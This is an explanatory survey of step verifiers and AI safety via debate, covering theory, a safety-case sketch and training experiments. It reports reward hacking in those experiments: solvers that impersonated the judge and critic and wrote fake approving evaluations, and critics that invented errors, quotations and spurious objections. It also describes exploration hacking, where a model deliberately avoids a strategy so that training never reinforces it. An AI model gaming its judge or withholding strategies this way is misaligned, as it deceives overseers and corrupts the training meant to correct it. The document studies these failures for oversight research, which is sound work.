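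Other tests had similar results. *LeanPRM* (2026) is a benchmark whose labels were established partly with the proof checker Lean. On it, four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in solutions to the six problems of a US olympiad and asked 20 models to grade them from 0 to 7. None matched the agreement between two human experts, which was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

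Verifiers can nevertheless be useful in research. In OSVerify, a method by Nie and colleagues, one model proposes errors and another checks each of them, much as in DeepSeek's labelling procedure. Using stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that the team reviewed. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions held after revision. OSVerify also found an error in an early proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a long-standing problem in number theory, that human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by strong models had missed.

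### Step critiques trained only on the final verdict

Two other systems prompt a model to criticise every step but reward it only for correctly judging whether the final answer is right. Neither checks the criticisms themselves, so both have the weakness DeepSeek found in its first verifier.

*RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy and a verifier in alternation. The verifier labels each step, then outputs a verdict on whether the whole solution is correct. Apart from a format term, the verifier's reward is 1 if that verdict matches the answer label and 0 otherwise. The policy learns from the answer label and the verifier's step labels, combined in the global step reward that ScalePRM later adopted.

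At first, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to reject everything. The team fixed this by giving more weight to each solution of the rarer kind, with weights inversely proportional to the square root of each kind's count. If wrong solutions are four times as common as right ones, each right one counts twice as much as each wrong one. To limit reward hacking, they also reduced the weight of the step rewards during training, from 0.1 to 0.001 in the main experiments.

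The policy averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for a policy trained on answers alone. The verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, above the 32.6 of a prompted model of the same size and family but below the 56.5 that Zheng and colleagues got from human labels. Zha and colleagues also tested step labels directly on a simple task, joining the last letters of a list of words, and found that the labels became more accurate during training. But a wrong letter in that task almost always makes the answer wrong, so the verdict on the final answer is an unusually good indicator of whether the steps are correct.

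In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025), a single 1.5B model writes a step, criticises it, and continues. The model was first trained to imitate about 5,000 solutions with critiques written by GPT-5, so the method started with step labels from a much stronger model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the critiques when the label on the last step matched whether the answer was right. This raised the F1 score of the step labels from 46.4 to 67.4, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. On AIME 2024, replacing GPT-5-mini with Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed the score, although Claude marked only about half as many steps as wrong.

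So rewarding the final verdict can improve step critiques, at least when an error leads to a wrong answer. It doesn't help when a wrong step still gives the right answer, as when a solution finds 16/64 of 200 by cancelling the sixes and gets 50. A critic that objects to the cancelling but accepts the 50 gets the same reward as one that approves every step, and a critic that rejects the 50 because of the cancelling loses the reward.

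Kong and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward directly. A verifier rewarded only for its verdicts reached an F1 score of 66.4 on the 94 held-out proofs, while one also rewarded for its reasons reached 69.0. The score counts only verdicts, so better reasons seem to have led to better verdicts, though the difference is small for so few proofs.

Xu and colleagues saw no signs of reward hacking, but their main experiment didn't reward the policy for having its steps approved. When they added that reward, single-attempt accuracy rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, while the chance of solving a problem in eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. They concluded that the gain was not robust. Their critic still accepted more than half of the wrong final answers, so a policy would have many of the critic's errors to exploit.

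## Settling a long argument by checking one disputed step: the theory of debate

DeepSeek's meta-verifier only checks whether a reported fault is real, so it doesn't have to search the proof for faults itself. Debate extends this division of labour. Two models argue over a solution, each challenge narrows the dispute, and the judge checks only the step on which they still disagree. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions too hard for the people supervising them.

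In the debate game, two models are given a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and a judge then decides which model gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, so each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The judge's verdict is the only reward, so the game needs no labels for steps or answers.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

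Take an old "proof" that 2 = 1, in which b is not zero:

1. a = b
2. a² = ab
3. a² − b² = ab − b²
4. (a + b)(a − b) = ab − b²
5. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)
6. a + b = b
7. b + b = b
8. 2b = b
9. 2 = 1

One model, the proposer, claims that line 9 follows from line 1. The other, the critic, disagrees, so the proposer offers line 5 as a halfway point and the critic has to say which half contains the error. It can do this by setting a and b to 1. Line 5 becomes 0 = 0, which is true, while line 9 is false, so the error is in the second half. Line 7 becomes 2 = 1, so the error is between lines 5 and 7. Line 6 also becomes 2 = 1, so the error is in the step from line 5 to line 6. The judge sees that this step divides by a − b, which is zero, and the critic wins.

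Each challenge halves the part of the argument still in dispute, as in OmegaPRM's binary search, so 1,000 steps take ten challenges and a million take twenty. The last check doesn't use the final answer, so a critic could also single out a faulty step that leads to a right answer, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to work out that 16/64 of 200 is 50.

Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long. One model claims that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake, the other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and the models keep arguing until they reach an inference simple enough for the judge. Even a judge who has never heard of a functor can see that if forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, then the free functor is unique. Irving and colleagues expected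 this example to leave readers uneasy, and said that only experiments could show whether people judge such inferences well.

### What the honest side must be able to do

Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For the honest debater to win, an honest critic must be able to tell which part contains the error each time the argument is split, and an honest proposer must be able to supply correct intermediate claims and defend whichever one the critic attacks.

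Irving and colleagues proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge limited to short calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the primes below a huge number x. The proposer states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, the critic picks the half with the false count, and they repeat this until a single number remains. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. But the critic has to know the correct count for every range, which may take far more computation than any real model could do.

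Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. A small network that saw six random pixels of an image named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time otherwise. Halving a proof requires the same kind of commitment, so the proposer can't change line 5 after the critic has accepted it.

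### Flaws that neither side can locate

The critic of the 2 = 1 proof could easily test each half, but other arguments may have no such test. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people over physics problems. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. They call this an obfuscated argument.

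RSA-2048, a number chosen to be hard to factor, is a simple example. An efficient test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal a factor. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but a critic who could reliably tell which could use that ability to factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano also show how to build such arguments of any size. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first claim is false. The same trick splits each of these claims into two more. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. If each chosen statement was as likely to be true as false, every claim is equally likely to be the false one.

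Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw that nobody can locate. A critic who must name the flawed step will pick the right one about once in 1,000 tries, so the dishonest proposer wins 99.9% of the debates. Checking steps at random hardly helps. If a judge starts out 50% confident in the argument and finds that 100 randomly chosen steps are all correct, the judge should be only about 53% confident afterwards, because the flawed argument would pass the same checks nine times in ten.

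Letting the critic win by saying there must be a flaw somewhere doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest critic could say the same about any long, sound argument. Whether the argument is flawed or sound, the judge sees steps that look right wherever anyone checks, and two debaters who disagree about the rest.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA example to fool a judge, since an honest debater could explain why factors are hard to find. An honest debater had no similar explanation for the physics arguments, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every problem they studied. Honest arguments were long too, and often needed a judge who was at least 99% sure of individual claims. They concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has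 many flaws. Later work has developed both options.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) took the first option in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The proposer writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, the critic points to one wrong step, and the judge checks that step. An honest critic can find the flaw in a 1,000-step argument by reading all 1,000 steps. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does little more work than the argument itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the argument's length.

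The protocol also lets a debater cross-examine separate copies of its opponent. The copies can't see each other's answers, which makes it harder for the opponent to keep a false story consistent.

Human judgments are often uncertain, so a second version has the proposer state how likely a person is to agree with each judgment. Suppose the proposer is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and excludes one because it estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study. If the critic objects to this estimate, human raters judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

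Small errors in these probabilities can add up, so the guarantee depends on a constant K. If every probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final conclusion is off by at most Kδ. The number of human judgments grows with K². For a calculation in which every small error affects the conclusion, K can be as large as the number of steps, and the method saves no human judgments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. They treat the argument as a circuit of simple logic gates. The proposer writes down the output of every gate and the critic gives the address of a wrong one. The judge reads the address, the gate's output and its two inputs, so for a circuit of s gates the number of bits is at most

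$$
\log_2 s + 3
$$

That is 23 bits for a million gates. They also proved that for any question in a slight extension of PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the question's length. No method can do much better, since a judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the question. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and allow very long transcripts. The amount the judge reads is therefore not the main obstacle to debate, though even a few bits can be hard to judge.

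The main obstacle for doubly-efficient debate is the need to write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a model's own calculation may be short while a version that a person could check is too long to produce. The debaters must then return to splitting claims and exploring only part of the argument, which brings back the problem of flaws that nobody can locate.

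### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in June 2025, lets the critic express uncertainty about where the flaw is. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues corrected the main theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026) after finding that the original definition of stability caused an error.

The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. Each round then has three moves:

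1. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the next claim to split.

The prover earns a reward if the estimator's next probabilities move in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if they move the other way. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if the estimator's first probability favors the prover's answer.

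Suppose the prover defends the flawed 1,000-step argument by splitting it into ten parts, then splitting one of those into ten, and so on until a single step remains. The estimator knows that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. It can give each of the first ten parts a 0.9 probability of being sound, each of the next ten 0.99, and each single step 0.999. These figures agree with one another, so disputing them earns nothing on average in the first rounds. If the prover says at the end that 0.999 is too low, it gains 0.001 when the step is sound and loses 0.999 when it is the flawed one. Its average gain is

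$$
0.999\times 0.001 \;-\; 0.001\times 0.999 \;=\; 0
$$

So the prover can't profit from a flaw that it can't locate either. The estimator never has to name the faulty step.

The theorem makes two promises about a debate of d rounds. An honest prover can win an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, against any estimator, if it knows the right answers to its subclaims and its splits meet a stability condition with constant ρ. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

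$$
\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta
$$

where η is an error that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. A prover that often lies therefore earns less than an honest one could. The second promise doesn't require stability, so an unstable split may cost an honest prover the debate but doesn't help a dishonest one.

The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover if each split has few parts, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of parts. The proof shows that such an estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it requires the right answers, so ordinary training would have to find the estimator some other way.

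### When a few errors can't change the conclusion

A split is stable if small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. Stability requires that when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, even if the errors occur in the most damaging combination.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong. This gives ρ = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

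If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one bad study overturns the result and ρ is 50. A 2% doubt about each of the 50 could then mean that the conclusion always fails, because a different study might be the bad one each time. A proof in which every step is necessary has the same weakness. The estimates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 used to expose an obfuscated argument would work almost as well against a sound 1,000-step proof, since the honest prover would gain only 0.001 at the end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

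*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) reached stronger guarantees with a simpler game. The proposer splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic can then win at once by showing that the split is too sensitive, or else it picks a subclaim to pursue. If the proposer falsely claims that two-thirds of the studies support the drug, at least a quarter of the studies it counts as supportive are not, so a random pick finds a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. In general, the chance is at least 1/ρ per round and 1/ρ^d over d rounds.

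With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the critic catches a lie about once in 1,024 debates. At 99 subclaims per split, searching the whole tree would mean checking about 9.5 billion claims. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's.

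Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can work with substantially fewer than ρ^d human judgments if it treats those judgments as a black box. In a step-by-step proof where all ten parts of each split are necessary, ρ is 10, so three rounds give 10³ = 1,000. The critic again finds the flaw only about once in 1,000 tries, unless it can recognise which part is wrong.

### What the theorems take for granted

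The theorems describe players that have already learned to play well. Irving and colleagues worried that training might cycle. Both models could become honest and lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One could then start lying again and win for a while.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues studied debaters that don't know in advance how the judge decides and have to learn it from the verdicts. They found problems that opposing debaters can never learn, although cooperating ones would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. This shows that a winning strategy can exist without training being able to find it, but not that real models will fail to learn. Google DeepMind's experiments test debate training on real models.

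Learning is even harder when the judge makes mistakes. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems on which a few wrong verdicts cause several times as many wrong answers, even with the best possible learner. Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones because a debater can steer the debate towards them. For example, if the judge accepts cancelling the sixes in 16/64 because the result, 1/4, is correct, the critic can identify the exact faulty step and still lose.

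Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether two models will have equal abilities and whether one of them will be truthful. Their protocols use a single model, and the judge spot-checks the human judgments that the model reports. One kind of protocol works if the conclusion is stable, in the sense that a small share of wrong judgments wouldn't change it. Another kind doesn't need stability, but it requires the source of the answers to have a strong algebraic structure. A database can be converted into that form.

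### What a safety case would still need

In May 2025, UK AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Here the system is a research agent that works inside an AI company, in a datacentre with no outside connection. The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
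2. With those strategies, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate that low.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The institute says nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. The largest gap is in the first claim, because a model might deliberately avoid a strategy that would earn it more reward, such as a counterargument it doesn't want people to know about, so that training never reinforces that strategy. The sketch calls this exploration hacking, and its authors don't know how to rule it out. They also have only weak evidence that ordinary training can find the best strategies in a realistic amount of time.

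For the second claim, the institute has no evidence yet that real research questions are stable, and it considers reliable human judgment one of the hardest parts. People may share biases that a debater can exploit. A prover could also change a word's meaning between subclaims. Each subclaim might then look right to a judge who sees it alone, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to expose the switch.

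The last two claims hold only where a few mistakes do little damage. In a high-stakes setting, a single wrong answer could do unacceptable harm before further training could correct the system. The institute also considers it an open problem how far honest answers to questions make a system's actions safe.

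## Training a solver and a critic before a weaker judge: Google DeepMind's experiments

The theory of debate leaves open whether ordinary training can produce good debaters. Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) by training a Gemini model to play both sides of a short debate about mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model's verdict replaces the reference answer.

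### One solution, one critique, eight votes

A single policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both solver and critic under different prompts. The solver writes a solution to a competition problem similar to those on AIME, and the critic argues against that solution. Both reason privately before they write. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stay frozen. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, then decides whether the final answer is right.

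The judge votes eight times on each debate. If a share r of the votes goes to the solver, the solver earns r and the critic earns 1 − r. For example, if the solver gets six of the eight votes, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The researchers used reference answers only to measure the effects of training, not to compute the rewards.

The experiments use a weak judge to imitate a supervisor less capable than the model being supervised. The judge can solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The policy starts slightly below that level and overtakes the judge after a little training.

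For each problem, the program picks one turn of the debate at random. It samples the earlier turns once, then samples several versions of the chosen turn and continues the debate from each until the judge gives a verdict. It updates the policy only on the chosen turn, so about half of each batch trains the solver and the other half trains the critic.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other rewards. One came from the judge reading the solution without a critique. The other was RLVR, which shows roughly how well the policy could do with a perfect check on its answers.

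They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$
\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}
$$

where the judge accepted a right answers and b wrong ones, and rejected c right answers and d wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1 and guessing scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts all 75 along with 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Its verdicts are 80% accurate, but its coefficient is only 0.40. The researchers treated a fall in this coefficient during training as reward hacking.

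### Solutions written to please the judge

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's reliability fell. The solver had learned to write in an authoritative tone, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. The impersonations appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated the solver's steps.

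In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon, given that the secretary typed letter 8 before lunch. The solver wrongly assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, which left a free choice for each of the other seven letters, and answered 2⁷ = 128. The secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may receive it after typing some of the others, and the correct answer is 704. The solver added that "Bob can't find flaws", using the critic's name from its prompt, although no critic was taking part. It also wrote an approving evaluation on the judge's behalf, and the judge accepted the solution.

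With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver stayed near its best accuracy. The table gives the peak accuracy on held-out problems and the lower end of the 95% interval.

| Reward | Peak accuracy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues express the gain as a share of the gap between the judge alone and RLVR:

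$$
\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%
$$

The two-point gain is better established than the 45%, because it comes from four debate runs and three runs without a critic, while the 45% also depends on a single RLVR run. If RLVR's true peak were at its lower bound, two points would be about two-thirds of the gap. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

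In practice, staying near peak accuracy matters more than reaching a slightly higher peak. Without reference answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so a developer who trains against the judge alone could easily continue past that point.

Irving and colleagues had worried that debate training might cycle, with players losing and relearning the same skills. To check, Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics from slightly different points in training. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of the run and the solver for the first 40%. After that, the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear sign of cycling.

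Debate training was slower, though, because it needed a quarter of the usual learning rate to remain stable and only half of each batch improved the solver. The solver and critic may also interfere with each other when they share one set of weights, but separate weights would double the memory required.

### A verdict on the answer, not on the steps

The judge's instructions are to decide whether the final answer is correct. Their only rule about reasoning is to reject a solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it. Otherwise, a faulty step matters only if it makes the answer wrong.

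If a solver works out 16/64 of 200 by cancelling the sixes, an honest critic can identify the invalid step, but the judge should still rule for the solver because 50 is correct. The judge then has to work out the answer itself, because it can't trust the solver's derivation. In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the judge checks only the disputed step. Kenton and colleagues accept that their version loses part of this advantage. Their version also allows only one critique and at most one rebuttal, so it never narrows down a long argument and doesn't test whether obfuscated arguments would defeat the critic.

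Criticism of a step can still decide the judge's verdict when the answer depends on that step. In one debate, the solver had to minimise an expression whose value depends on a sum E. It showed that E must be at least about 3.62 and calculated its answer from that value. The critic objected that E cannot equal 3.62, because a cubic equation that must have three positive roots would then have only one real root. The judge confirmed this and rejected the answer.

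How reliably a right answer indicates sound steps depends on the models and the problems. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes trial debates on mathematics problems in which models reached right answers through nonsensical steps. The same thing happened on olympiad problems released within the previous few months, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. The researchers concluded that debate was poorly suited to judging final answers in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues' results show that debate can help the solver anyway, but they measured only final answers, so their results don't show whether the solver's steps became sounder.

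In an experiment without a critic, the researchers also tried to make solutions easier to check by requiring numbered steps, each with a character limit. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. They suspect that the format took up capacity the model needed for mathematics. Because the judge still ruled on the final answer, the result is evidence against the format but not against judging each step.

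In another attempt without a critic, the judge saw two solutions and was asked to pick the better one. The policy learned to exploit the judge even faster, although seeing a right solution might have made a wrong one less convincing. This happened because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

### What the critic learned

In early runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer and it soon won almost every debate, because it had learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long replies. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic more the further it exceeded the limit. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated the game.

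The researchers think that debate training leads to a hacked judge unless something restrains the players. They restrain the length of replies, but 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error, and a critic can still mislead a judge in a short reply.

The critic learned to object even to correct solutions. Its usual prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end. A second prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, led to the same behavior. The reward explains this, because a critic that confirms a correct solution gives up any votes it might have won by objecting.

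Many of the late objections were legitimate complaints about skipped steps or unjustified claims. Others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles won a few votes but seldom a majority. In one debate about a geometric sequence, the critic claimed the solver had contradicted itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and found the solver was right.

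To test how much debate depends on such careful judging, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and put its claims in capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. The judge's reliability fell fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the solver could also write a rebuttal.

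With the rebuttal, the solver trained with the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a critic. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference. The extra round therefore seems to make up for some of the judge's weakness, but the rebuttals were not good arguments. The solver also used bold text, capitals and accusations against the critic.

The researchers next told the solver to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, with lines such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training it learned to ignore the instruction, since solving the problem was an easier way to earn reward. Its accuracy recovered to a peak similar to the one under the normal prompt, both with and without a critic, and the critic again kept the judge more reliable.

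With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead. The critic invented arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this because the inventions misled the judge. The solver still became about as accurate as in ordinary debate. The researchers note that these tests are fairly mild. A goal that comes from a prompt is probably easier to train away than one the model has learned.

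A critic trained to help the judge may also have difficulty persuading it. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and trained the critic with reference answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have stuck too closely to its initial assessment, or its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from.

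### Better solutions from a judge that rejects them

In July 2026, another team described a smaller experiment with open models. The solver and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model from Meta. The solver and critic debated the harder problems in MATH. One version of the debate had a solution and a critique, and another added a rebuttal and then a final reply from the critic.

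The solver's accuracy rose in both versions and ended between the results for the judge alone and for RLVR, but the judge got worse. In the four-turn version, the judge's agreement with the reference answers dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mostly because it started rejecting correct solutions.

The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, for example by declaring that it fell short of a complete proof, whether or not anything was wrong. The researchers call these spurious critiques. In the four-turn version, the critic also learned to agree with the solver at first and then reverse itself in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The researchers blame the rules of the game, which reward the critic only when the judge rejects the solution and always give the critic the last word. They suggest penalising critiques that the solver can show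 to be baseless, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time.

The solver could improve even as its judge deteriorated because the solver learns from differences in reward between its attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A right solution then receives 0.15 more reward on average, so training continues to favor right solutions. If a persuasive solver gets 95% of both accepted, the difference is zero, and training can only reward further persuasion. A judge that is too harsh can therefore do less damage to the solver than one that is too lenient, although a judge that rejected everything would give the solver nothing to learn from.

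That is little help to anyone who wants to use the critiques or rely on the judge's verdicts. The experiment's curves also come from a single random seed, and the team did not test whether a fixed critic would have worked just as well.

### When a critique helps the judge

Debate can only help if the critic knows something the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this without training any model. They gave weaker judges programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ask for the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. In one condition, the solver defended its answer alone, and in the other, a copy of the solver acted as a critic that could agree or disagree.

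They scored the verdicts with macro-F1, the average of separate F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect answers. This differs from the F1 used on ProcessBench. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
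| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones in the three pairs where debate helped, but not in the other two. Every model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage did not predict where debate would help.

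The judge also had to test the critic's claims. One programming task was to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The solver's program didn't account for the smallest possible sum, 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the sum must be at least 5, and changed its verdict. In a debate between the gpt-oss models, the critic correctly objected that a program failed at n = 0, but the judge wrongly replied that the program handled this case separately.

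Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, too few to establish a general rule. The two conditions held or failed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The size of the gain also depends on the judge and its prompt. A simpler judge prompt cut the first pair's gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. With the original prompt, replacing that pair's judge with a model as strong as the debaters cut the gain to 3.3 points, mainly because the new judge did much better than the old one without a critic.

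Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three pairs where debate helped, verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time. This fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that a rebuttal didn't help with their normal judge. Rebuttals could still help during training, where a solver that has to answer objections might write differently.

### Choosing the strongest critique instead of training one

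Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, used Best-of-N to approximate training with less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, the judge, a smaller Qwen model, estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

The strength of the imitation depends on how many samples each player may choose from. If the program ranks N solutions from worst to best, the chance that the best of n random draws is the solution with rank k is

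$$
P(k) = \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n
$$

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being chosen instead of 2%. The critic's choice works the same way but favors critiques that lower the judge's score. The program computes each solution's expected score against that critic, and the solver then chooses among the solutions by those scores.

When the solver chose its answers by the judge's score alone, its accuracy on programming problems fell as the score rose, but its accuracy on grid puzzles improved by about 20 points. Adding a critic made the solver more accurate on the programming problems and on formal proofs in Lean. Letting the critic choose its strongest critique made almost no further difference. A rebuttal helped on programs and puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs. The main experiments covered only 28 problems, and the group says it can't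 detect small benefits from a stronger critic.

In a follow-up, the group found that extra critiques helped mostly because the judge's scores could be averaged. Its mean score over several ordinary critiques was much more reliable than its score after one, while picking the most damaging critique rarely added anything.

One of the group's examples shows that the critique that most lowers a judge's confidence can itself contain an error. A program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. A weak critique accepted that value and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A strong critique put the value at 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The correct value is 5, since the first move reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four more moves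 on average. The strong critique was right that the formula fails, but it miscalculated the correct value.

### Why the studies disagree about hacking

Kenton and colleagues report that debate reduces hacking, but in the July experiment, hacking got worse. The results conflict partly because different models did the hacking. In the DeepMind runs without a critic, the solver deceived the judge into accepting wrong answers, and adding a critic largely stopped this. In the July experiment, the critic deceived the judge into rejecting right answers. DeepMind's critic also did this before the team gave it a word limit.

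Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic also spoke last in the main experiment and the judge remained fairly reliable. However, a critic needs two turns to make a late reversal, and DeepMind's critic had only one.

The length of the critic's replies is a more likely explanation. The July experiment allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, several times DeepMind's limits. The judges also differed. Llama 3.1 8B is a weak judge, and DeepMind's own weakened judge was misled by bluffs. But when the July experiment used a judge as strong as the debaters, that judge still came to reject more correct solutions, though the increase was slower.

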